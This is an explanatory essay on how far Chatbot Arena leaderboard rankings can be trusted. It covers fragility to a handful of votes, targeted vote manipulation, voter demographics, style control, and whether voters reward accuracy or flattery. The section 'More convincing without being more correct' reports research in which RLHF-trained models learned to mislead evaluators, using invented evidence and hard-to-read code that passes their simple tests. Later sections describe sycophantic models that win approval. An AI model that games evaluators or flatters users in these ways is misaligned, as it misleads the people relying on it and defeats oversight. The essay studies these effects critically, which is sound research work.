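In a simplified case with only B and D, the first phase consists entirely of the first task and the second phase entirely of the other. If D stays, B wins 90% of the early battles and 20% of the later ones, which is 55% overall and gives B a lead of 35 points. If D retires after the first phase, only the early battles exist, so B's share is 90% and its lead is 382 points. Doubling or tripling the weight of those battles leaves B's share at 90%. Reweighting can change how much the existing votes count, but it can't supply the votes that D would have received on the second task. The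 reply therefore addresses the complaint about uneven sampling but not the one about retirement.

If D had faced some prompts of the second type before it retired, Arena could do better by giving those votes more weight, so that D's record matched the current mix of prompts. This would work only if Arena's labels captured what had changed about the prompts. D's interval would also widen a lot, because its score would depend on a few votes.

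The size of the problem on the real leaderboard is less clear. Few real models are likely to beat another model 90% of the time on one topic and only 20% on another. Chen and colleagues also found steady results for unchanging models in 2024, which suggests that ordinary drift in the prompts did little to distort the ranking over that year.

A larger shift came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats. The prompts in these chats are harder and include more coding. Models retired before the experiment with these chats began have no such votes, so a claim that this year's model is exactly 80 points better than one from 2024 deserves some caution.

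The hospital has less reason to worry, because both of its candidates are current models that face the same prompts. Old battles against retired opponents can still distort their scores indirectly, because those battles count towards the scores of active models.

### How few votes can change the leader

Another test of stability is how many votes would have to change for a different model to come first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing a very small number of votes was enough. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes.

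The method estimates how much each vote moves the gap between two models at the boundary. It changes the votes with the largest effect, up to 5% of the total, then refits the models' strengths to confirm the result. On a public set of 57,477 Arena votes covering 64 models, dropping five votes or reversing three, each less than 0.01% of the total, changed the leader. Adding nine votes also changed the leader.

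The ranking from MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 human comparisons of chatbots, was less fragile. Changing the leader required dropping 92 votes (2.7%) or reversing 46, presumably because the leader was further ahead. Rankings outside AI can be fragile too. In a set of 109,892 basketball results, dropping 24 games changed the top team.

These percentages sound more alarming than they should, because most of the votes in the total have little to do with first place. In the November table, Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead is worth about one percentage point of win rate, and Carbon had 4,262 votes. Reversing about 43 of its wins would erase the lead, if we ignore reweighting. That is 1% of Carbon's votes but only about 0.0005% of the 9.2 million on the board. A few votes can also decide a close election, and the confidence intervals already showed that this contest was close.

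Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to end up ahead by more than the confidence intervals allowed for. This took 13 times as many changes on average, though it was still possible within the 5% limit for several datasets. Random changes barely affected the overall order. The results therefore give little reason to worry about a few careless voters, and more reason to worry about people who choose their votes to change the ranking.

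### Dishonest votes

Someone with a stake in a model could vote for it whenever it appears, or organise others to do so. Keeping the models anonymous makes this harder, but only as long as voters can't tell which model they are reading. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that well-chosen votes could promote or demote a particular model with fewer changes than earlier manipulation methods needed.

Arena filters out bad votes in several ways. It removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes around 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has discarded votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, and in January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently. This change moved the rankings only slightly, although boards and models with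 few votes could shift more.

Filters like these should catch people who vote at random or repeat themselves, but it is harder to know how well they catch someone who mostly votes like everyone else. Outsiders can't easily check because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases its data, as Singh and colleagues point out. An independent audit of the raw votes would help a lot.

### Two biases corrected in May 2026

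Honest votes can be biased too. Arena found two biases, which it described as new, in votes from direct chats that it had turned into battles. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation.

The bias towards the left seems to be specific to these battles. In the ordinary votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, the first and second answers won almost equally often. If Arena assigns the sides at random, every model benefits from the bias about half the time, so it does little harm beyond shrinking the gaps between models, as the arbitrary votes on greetings also do.

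The company bias is more serious because it doesn't even out. If people often chose a company's models for direct chats, its other models would appear more often in conversations that one of its models had started. The company's popularity would then raise its scores, even though voters didn't know whose answers they were reading.

Arena corrected for both biases on its text, vision, search and document boards by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, the probability that A wins now depends on

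(a − b) + position effect + company effect

where the position effect applies only in converted chats, and the company effect applies when one of the two models shares a company with the earlier conversation. The computer estimates these effects from the votes at the same time as the strengths, and the ranking then uses the strengths alone. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, works in much the same way.

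This correction is sensible, but it uses one average effect for all models and conversations, and it can remove only the biases Arena thought to look for. Arena must also decide what counts as bias. Suppose a user has spent an hour on a report with one Claude model and then prefers another Claude model's next paragraph. The user may simply like a familiar tone, in which case the preference shouldn't raise the second model's general score. But the second model may also be better at continuing that draft, and Arena can't tell the two explanations apart using only the votes.

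## Whose preferences, and on which prompts, does the ranking record?

Even a perfectly computed Arena score reflects only the preferences of the people who voted, on the prompts they entered. Those people found the website and chose to vote, and nobody selected them to represent a wider public.

### Who visits Arena

The prompts give some idea of who the visitors are. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* reports that about 28% of prompts are in software and IT, 25% in writing and language, and 17% in the sciences. Jung and colleagues found a similar share for software. Students and hobbyists also ask about code, so these figures don't show how many voters work in software, but the proportion is probably far higher than in the general public.

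Other groups of people ask about different topics. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and let them choose their own topics. Health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations, while technology accounted for only 8.1%. On compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena, education is the second-largest category, with 14% of prompts. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) say in *compar:IA* that this may be because many schools use the site.

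Some visitors also cast far more votes than others. In Chen and colleagues' data from 2023 and 2024, the most active 1% of network addresses cast 22% of the votes, or roughly 60 votes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. A busy address could belong to a university with many voters, though.

The language mix of prompts has changed a great deal. Singh and colleagues found that English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and was back down to 6.2% ten months later. A model unusually good at Russian would have gained from these shifts without improving.

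### Repeated prompts and short ones

Visitors often repeat one another's prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. About 20% of the prompts were duplicates, and the share was 26.5% in March 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a popular trick question, how many r's there are in "strawberry".

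That roughly fits LMArena's own figure that 70% of prompts each month are new. Repeated prompts probably have only a modest direct effect on scores, because Arena limits them. Their more important effect is to help labs that train on past prompts.

The platform has also limited what people can ask. When Singh and colleagues studied it, a prompt could have at most 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 English words, which is too short for most contracts or a long patient record. About 86% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied came from conversations with only one prompt. Since March 2026 Arena has had a separate board for questions about uploaded PDF files. That board covers some of the missing work with long documents, but readers of the text board can't learn from its votes how the models there would handle such documents.

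### Arena's expert and occupational boards

Arena has responded to complaints about its mix of prompts mainly by ranking models on subsets of those prompts. In November 2025 it introduced an Expert board and eight occupational boards, including ones for law and government, mathematics, and medicine and healthcare. A language model sorts the prompts into 23 fields, which LMArena adapted from the US government's classification of occupations. Another model checks each prompt, without the answers, for expert reasoning, and about 5.5% of prompts pass this check.

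The Expert board separates strong models more clearly than ordinary votes do. The top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts and 56 on ordinary ones. LMArena used random samples of ordinary votes of the same size for the comparison, so the smaller number of expert votes couldn't explain the difference. The order also changed, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining a lot on the Expert board and GPT-4o losing a lot.

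However, the expert label describes how difficult a prompt is, and the person who writes the prompt and votes on the answers may not be an expert. One of LMArena's examples asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A professor of economics could have written it, but so could a student who had just met the theorem in a lecture and couldn't tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one.

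The hospital from the earlier example would look at the medical board. When LMArena introduced the boards, GPT-4o scored highly there, even though it did poorly on expert prompts in general. This may be because most medical prompts come from people with symptoms rather than from doctors. If so, the board is a better guide to how well a model answers patients' questions than to how well it drafts discharge letters, and the hospital needs an assistant for both.

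The narrower boards are also less precise, since a model with 20,000 votes overall would have only about 1,100 on expert prompts.

Readers can also choose the mix themselves with a tool built by Jung and colleagues. They select and weight topics, read sample prompts to check that they fit, and see the ranking change. The choice of topic can matter a lot. The ranking for home maintenance had a correlation of over 0.93 with the overall ranking, compared with only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

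LMArena gave the eight occupational fields equal weight and recalculated the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1445. This kind of reweighting is useful to anyone whose work differs from the average visitor's. But it changes only how much the prompts count, so a teacher who gives education a high weight still gets the votes of whoever happened to ask LMArena about education.

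### How an average can fit nobody

Who votes matters because groups can disagree. Suppose programmers and teachers vote equally often on three models, A, B and C. Programmers rank them A, C, B, while teachers rank them B, C, A.

| Result | Programmers | Teachers | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| C beats A | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| C beats B | 80% | 40% | 60% |

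The Bradley-Terry model fits the combined results exactly and puts C about 70 points ahead, with A and B tied for second. Yet C is neither group's favorite, and neither group rates A and B equally. The ranking is accurate for the two groups combined, and C may well be the right choice for a company that has to offer everyone the same model, but a programmer or teacher who can choose freely should ignore the ranking.

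The result also depends on how many people from each group vote. If four in five voters are programmers, A comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

On some prompts, disagreement of this kind is hard to avoid. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right. Most answers presented several views, and 6% took a side. One-sided answers won 54% of the 81 battles that included one and had a winner, which is too close to half to show a preference either way. Voters may like or hate a one-sided answer depending on whether they share its view, so its success depends on which opinions are common among the visitors.

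### What other groups of voters prefer

To measure such differences, researchers need to know who is voting. Petrova and colleagues know this because they work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that recruited panels are better than volunteers, but the study's design improves on anonymous votes. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns before judging them, and the researchers weighted the results to match census data.

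Age affected the rankings most. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

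Chance accounts for some of this, especially lower in the ranking, where Petrova and colleagues couldn't separate many of the models statistically. But chance should affect the ethnic and political groups about as much, and their shifts were around half as large, so the age difference is probably real. Its cause is less clear. Older people may have had different tastes, or they may have asked about different things, since participants chose their own topics.

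*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found much less disagreement on a narrower question. It ranked models by how persuasive people found them, and nearly all groups defined by age, gender and politics gave the same ranking. Agreement with the overall ranking (1 is perfect) was 0.983 among people aged 18 to 30 and 0.934 among those aged 61 to 70. It fell to 0.776 among the over-70s, but that group was very small. Individual raters often disagreed with one another even though the group rankings matched.

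Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in the Prolific data, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also led LMArena's ranking when each field was weighted equally. Two very different crowds picked the same leader, although the lists of models weren't identical. The age differences therefore don't make Arena's ranking meaningless outside its own visitors.

The French votes suggest a larger gap. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA that had a winner. Mistral Medium 3.1, listed there as mistral-medium-2508, came second of 116 models. The same model was 30th in LMArena's reweighted list from November 2025. The comparison is rough because the two sites offer different models and adjusting the French ranking for formatting moves Mistral's model down to 15th. If the remaining gap comes from better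 French, it is useful information for a French school and is not evidence of bias among either site's voters.

compar:IA can't show how preferences differ between groups of French people. It requires no account and collects no information about age, education or profession, partly to protect privacy. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it impossible to correct for an unrepresentative set of users. They also expect few confidential work tasks, because the government may publish any prompt. Hospital letters, for example, will rarely appear on the site.

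A person's profession also seems to affect which models they prefer, beyond its effect on the topics they ask about. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report this in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, using more than 100,000 battles from a rival leaderboard run by their employer, Scale AI. If they are right, even a leaderboard restricted to legal prompts could rank models in the wrong order for lawyers when most of its voters are not lawyers.

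### One ranking per person

A group's ranking still averages its members' preferences, so some researchers have tried to rank models for individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04, and for 57% of the users the correlation was around zero or negative.

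These numbers probably exaggerate how much people's tastes differ. It takes thousands of votes to place a model accurately, and one person's votes are spread thinly over many models, so two people with identical tastes could easily end up with very different rankings. The correlations also depend heavily on the formula used to compute the rankings, which makes them weak evidence about people's tastes. The average correlation rose to 0.43 with Elo ratings, a method from chess that updates the scores after every game.

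In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) avoid much of this problem by pooling the votes. They used 115,396 English-language Arena battles to estimate how much voters value accuracy, length, tables and other features of an answer, and how widely these tastes vary from person to person. They then simulated users with different tastes and predicted which of ten models' answers each would prefer.

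Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average appeal, but for 53% of users another model was best. If each user got their own best model, its answers would beat Gemini's 55% of the time. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points, and only 26 points separate first place from tenth on Arena's text board. For someone choosing among the leading models, personal taste may therefore matter more than their order on Arena.

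Choosing the best of ten answers for each user and prompt raised the win rate to 65%, compared with 54% for a system that used the prompt but no information about the user. However, this would require generating ten answers to every question. A system that learned a user's tastes from 40 earlier votes and picked one model in advance won only 53% of the time. Telling Gemini what the user liked was much easier, and on a set of 100 prompts, the resulting answers beat the ordinary ones 68% of the time. All of these figures are predictions from a statistical model of old votes, and Fradkin and colleagues didn't test them on live users. Still, they suggest that many people could gain more from a few lines of instructions than from switching to a higher-ranked model.

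### Voters who became harder to please

Voters can also change over time. The study of unchanged, or "frozen", models by Chen and colleagues is the most thorough test of whether this affects the results. They gave each pair of models its own starting level and estimated one monthly change for all the pairs:

Chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + monthly change × months since May 2023

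Each pair's own baseline accounts for how good or bad the two models are, so the monthly change reflects only how verdicts on the same two models moved. The share of "both are bad" votes changed by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), compared with an average share of 17.1%. In 2024, which had 92% of the votes, the change was 1.91 points a month.

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner. Across the whole period, the share of battles with a winner fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties hardly moved. The stronger model's share of the votes with a winner still showed no trend in 2024, and the margin of error allows for a total change of at most about 1.9 points in either direction over seven months. In 2023, however, that share dropped by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models.

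To test whether the rejections came from Arena attracting more demanding visitors, Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same network addresses over time. Among 24,508 addresses that voted over a period of at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared only votes from the same address on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though the standard error was 0.68 because only 11,642 votes qualified. A change in who visits can't explain these results, except where several people share an address.

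Later newcomers were also stricter. With each month, a newcomer's first vote became 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Since they hadn't voted on Arena before, they presumably got their higher expectations from using AI elsewhere. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next, which fits with standards rising slowly with experience.

Changes to the site don't seem to explain the rise either. Arena's programmers changed the battle page 56 times during the period, but when the researchers counted only the trend between changes, the rise was still 1.03 points a month. It is harder to say how the voters' thinking changed. They may have wanted better answers, or they may have read the same answers more carefully and noticed more mistakes.

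### Why the order held while the verdicts moved

A voter's standards can rise without changing the order in which she ranks two answers. Suppose she would give answer A six out of ten and answer B five. If she accepts anything above four, she votes for A. If her standard later rises to seven, she rejects both, but she never votes for B. She needs a remembered standard to decide whether either answer is good enough, but not to choose between two answers on the same screen.

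The stronger model's share could still change, because higher standards also change which battles have a winner. If the remaining battles had been unusually close, that share would have fallen. The flat trend in 2024 is therefore evidence for the ranking, and it is stronger evidence because the languages on the site were changing so much in those years. But the trend is an average over many pairs, so some pairs could have moved in opposite directions. The order may also be steady among Arena's visitors but wrong for teachers or people over 55.

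Absolute verdicts from different years are much less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all battles in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Anyone measuring progress by that share would have concluded that AI hadn't improved in fifteen months.

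Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the drift measured on other frozen models, which serve as references. Suppose voters reject both answers in 25% of a new model's battles, and rejections on the reference pairs have risen by six percentage points since last year. By last year's standard, the new model's figure is about 19%. Of the 18 models in their test, 17 seemed to be getting worse before the correction. Afterwards, only three did, and one seemed to be getting better.

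The method works only if the reference models stay in use, but Arena retires old models. Keeping a few, preferably ones with public weights that no company can withdraw, would cost little. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They would publish both the corrected and the raw figures, because a lab needs to know if rising expectations have made its customers less satisfied, even if its model is as good as it was a year ago.

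## Do voters reward correct answers, or style and flattery?

The frozen models' stable ranking doesn't show that people vote for good answers, because it would have been just as stable if visitors always preferred the longer answer. Finding out whether they vote for good answers requires checking the answers themselves.

### How often voters agree with experts

Arena's founders ran an early check of this kind in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They drew 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then the top model, and Llama 2 13B, and others between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as the experts, compared the answers blind and checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle.

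| | Battles with Llama 2 13B | Battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Its win rate according to expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Its win rate according to expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

In the second set of battles, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no true answer. They think the voters fell short of the experts mostly by overlooking factual errors.

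The agreement figures overstate how well individual votes predict expert judgment, because GPT-4 Turbo won so often. Someone who ignored the answers and picked GPT-4 Turbo in a random 81% of the Llama battles would have agreed with the first expert about 75% of the time and with the second about 73%. The real voters agreed with them 72.8% and 77.8% of the time. In the battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo, voters beat this kind of guessing by roughly 7 and 12 percentage points. The comparison is approximate because it depends on how the researchers counted ties, but it suggests that a single vote is a fairly weak predictor of which of two answers an expert would choose.

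The votes were a much better guide to which model was stronger. Voters and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead of Llama, and the voters' mistakes mainly made its lead look smaller. Its win rate corresponds to a lead of about 250 points in the voters' judgments, and 330 and 370 points in the experts'.

GPT-4 Turbo was so far ahead, though, that voters could miss many errors and still rank it first. On the text board, only 26 points separate first and tenth place, which amounts to less than four percentage points of win rate. A model in the top ten could move up several places just because its mistakes are slightly harder to notice.

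### How much accuracy is worth in a vote

Fradkin and colleagues provide newer evidence on voters' tastes from Arena votes cast in 2024 and 2025. They used an AI model, GLM 5.2, to grade the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10.

Accuracy had the largest effect, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. All else equal, an average voter on an average prompt prefers an answer graded 7 to one graded 3 about 73% of the time, but a perfect answer to one graded 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, or roughly three times as long judging by the spread of lengths in the data, wins 60% of the time. In the same model, an answer graded 7 that is longer by this amount would beat a perfect one slightly more than half the time.

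So voters vote against bad answers, but they are much less sensitive to the difference between a good answer and a flawless one. This matters most near the top of the ranking, where very bad answers are presumably rare. Accuracy also counts for less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. There, the perfect answer's win rate against the one graded 7 falls from 57% to 54%.

An estimated 16% of voters seem not to care about accuracy at all, but this estimate assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. The data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer them. Grading errors probably explain some of the apparent indifference, because random errors would make voters look less attentive to accuracy than they are. When a second AI model regraded a sample, the two models agreed on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for an estimated 81% of answers, and they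 often disagreed about the middling ones.

### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used paid raters, rather than volunteers, to test what people notice when they rate AI answers. One group marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most written by language models, and another rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less.

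In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer in a particular tone. They also checked 300 of the answers for factual errors themselves. These are the results for three of the five tones, leaving out answers in which the model refused:

| Tone | Answers in which raters reported factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
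| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the differences within the right-hand column could easily be chance, but the gap between the two columns in the bottom row is too large for that. The raters missed most of the errors in the assertive answers, even though they were instructed to look for factual errors and to use Google or Wikipedia, which Arena's visitors are not.

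The models in this experiment are now very old, and the researchers who found the extra errors were testing their own hypothesis. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, with accuracy and other features equal, an assertive answer would beat a tentative one only about 51% of the time, which suggests that Arena's voters have little preference for an assertive tone itself. But this is an average effect on votes, and it doesn't show whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot, which Hosking and colleagues measured.

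Citations can create a similar impression of reliability. *Search Arena* (2025) examined votes on models that search the web, classified their citations by whether the source supports the claim, and estimated a coefficient for how strongly each type is associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently like to see sources but seldom open them. Answers with more citations may also be better in other ways, so the data don't prove that adding an irrelevant link wins votes.

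Hosking and colleagues found that when raters first checked for specific errors, their overall ratings tracked those errors more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't checked. As a partial remedy, a leaderboard could ask some of its voters to look for mistakes before voting. Fewer people would finish, but comparing their votes with ordinary ones would show how much the ranking depends on errors that people overlook.

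### More convincing without being more correct

Missed errors become a bigger problem when a model is trained on the judgments of the people who miss them. Labs often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgments of answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model so its answers get higher predicted scores.

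*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to judge the answers. In one experiment, they trained the predicting model on Arena votes. The language model then answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right, and were paid more for choosing correctly.

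After the training, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. They reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments.

A programming experiment gave a similar result. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and evaluators misjudged 45.7% of the programs, up from 31.3%. This time, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people usually test a program with a few simple inputs. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

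The three-minute limit probably made the first result more extreme. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and few people can read that much in three minutes. The models were also small, at about seven billion parameters, and later models make fewer mistakes. But people often ask an assistant about things they can't check, and Arena's visitors don't have to spend even three minutes on an answer. For such questions, a model's score could rise entirely because it gives better arguments for the same answers.

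### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it shouldn't. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for this fault. Sycophancy is hard to measure in votes because agreement is often appropriate. If a user says 17 is prime, for example, the better answer will usually confirm it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) dealt with this by using an AI grader to label both the user's claim and how each answer responded to it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to 12,759 Arena battles in which the user made a claim. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of battles, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time.

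Much of this preference is harmless. The difference between the two shares was 8.6 points overall and 14.2 points when users made a correct factual claim. More worryingly, it was 23.4 points when they made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, such as blaming a friend for a quarrel the user started. It was also twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones.

The 23.4 figure may be imprecise. The study reports categories with more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error for a category with about 100 would be around 14 points. The two answers also usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one could have been better in some other way. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a difference of −2.3 points for the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries designed to study diverse values. People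 don't always reward this kind of agreement, and Arena's voters seem to reward it more than some others do.

Experiments can avoid the problem of comparing different models by giving one model different instructions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

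Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to improve emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as significantly less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly.

Although users disliked being challenged, they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Their ratings are also partly reasonable. The question of whether a four-day week should be standard has no correct answer, and a person may want to discuss it without having every argument tested. The difficulty for a leaderboard is that the instructions that lowered satisfaction also made the model much better at sticking to the truth.

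Each of these participants saw only one version, whereas Arena's voters compare two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment closer to Arena's format, in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

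That last result weakens the case for reading a vote as a judgment of usefulness, at least when the conversation is about the user's own life or opinions. A question about a spreadsheet formula gives a model much less opportunity to flatter the user.

### How style control works

Arena has tried to remove some of these influences from its scores. In August 2024, people were questioning the ranking because GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was near the top, while Claude ranked lower than many users thought it deserved. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control in response.

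The method starts by measuring four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets 20/60, or 0.33. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets only 0.02, because readers would hardly notice the difference. The method then rescales these numbers so that the four features are comparable, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

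P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + style))

style = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

Here a and b are again the models' strengths, and each feature counts as positive when A's answer has more of it. The ranking uses only the strengths, as with Arena's later corrections for position and company. The calculation can separate style from strength because a model's answers vary in style. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the calculation attributes the difference to length.

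Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, which is a lead of 70 points. Both models use the same formatting, but A's answers are always one unit longer on the rescaled measure. Length alone would give A 56% of the wins against an equally strong opponent, which is worth 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points. Style control subtracts these points and leaves A with a lead of 27, which means A would be expected to win 54% of the battles if both models wrote answers of the same length.

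LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting. When it left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

The adjustment changed the ranking a lot. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed 1st. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd place to a tie for 1st.

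Style can matter even more in other settings. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which used human votes to rank ten models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes that picked a winner. Style control reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 365 points to 208.

### Emoji and tone

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emotional expression, because newer models seemed to be getting more enthusiastic. Sentiment control also adjusts for the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which an AI model classifies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for votes fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

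Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw win rate may partly reflect better models writing more cheerfully. After accounting for accuracy, formatting and the model that wrote the answer, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a positive tone raises the win rate only from 50% to about 51%.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because people ask for them, with prompts such as "Roast me". A model that responds politely to that prompt has failed at the task. If the calculation discounts its opponent's harsh tone as style, the opponent loses credit for doing what the user asked.

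### What style control can't separate

The same problem affects length. If a model sometimes checks its arithmetic in the answer, those answers are longer and more often correct, so they win more battles. Style control measures the length but not the checking, so these wins increase the length coefficient. This lowers the score of any model that writes long answers, including those whose extra length is useful. LMSYS acknowledged this risk and gave step-by-step explanations as an example.

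It is hard to tell how often voters reward style over correctness. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its score was 0.78 before style control and still 0.72 afterwards. The models that wrote more may really have been better, or the adjustment may have left much of the effect of length in place. We can't tell which from votes alone.

Style control also adjusts only for the features it measures. On the French site compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with winning after they accounted for the others. LMSYS's formula has four features, and vocabulary isn't one of them. The formula also omits confidence, agreement with the user and irrelevant citations, which are more likely to mislead people than an extra heading.

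The coefficients also vary between settings. Length dominated in LMSYS's data, but in *RSI Arena* lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made Bradley-Terry scores without a style correction the default on the search board while it studied the difference. This was sensible, because a correction of the wrong size can distort a ranking as much as no correction.

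Even within one setting, a coefficient averages over people who disagree. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table wins 54% of the time against an otherwise identical one without it, yet 42% of users prefer the version without. Emojis help slightly on average, but 46% of users dislike them.

Randomised experiments would help more than further adjustments of this kind. Arena could randomly show visitors either a plain or a heavily formatted version of the same answer, with identical wording. Any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test, because shortening an answer usually means leaving something out. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on both formatting and length.

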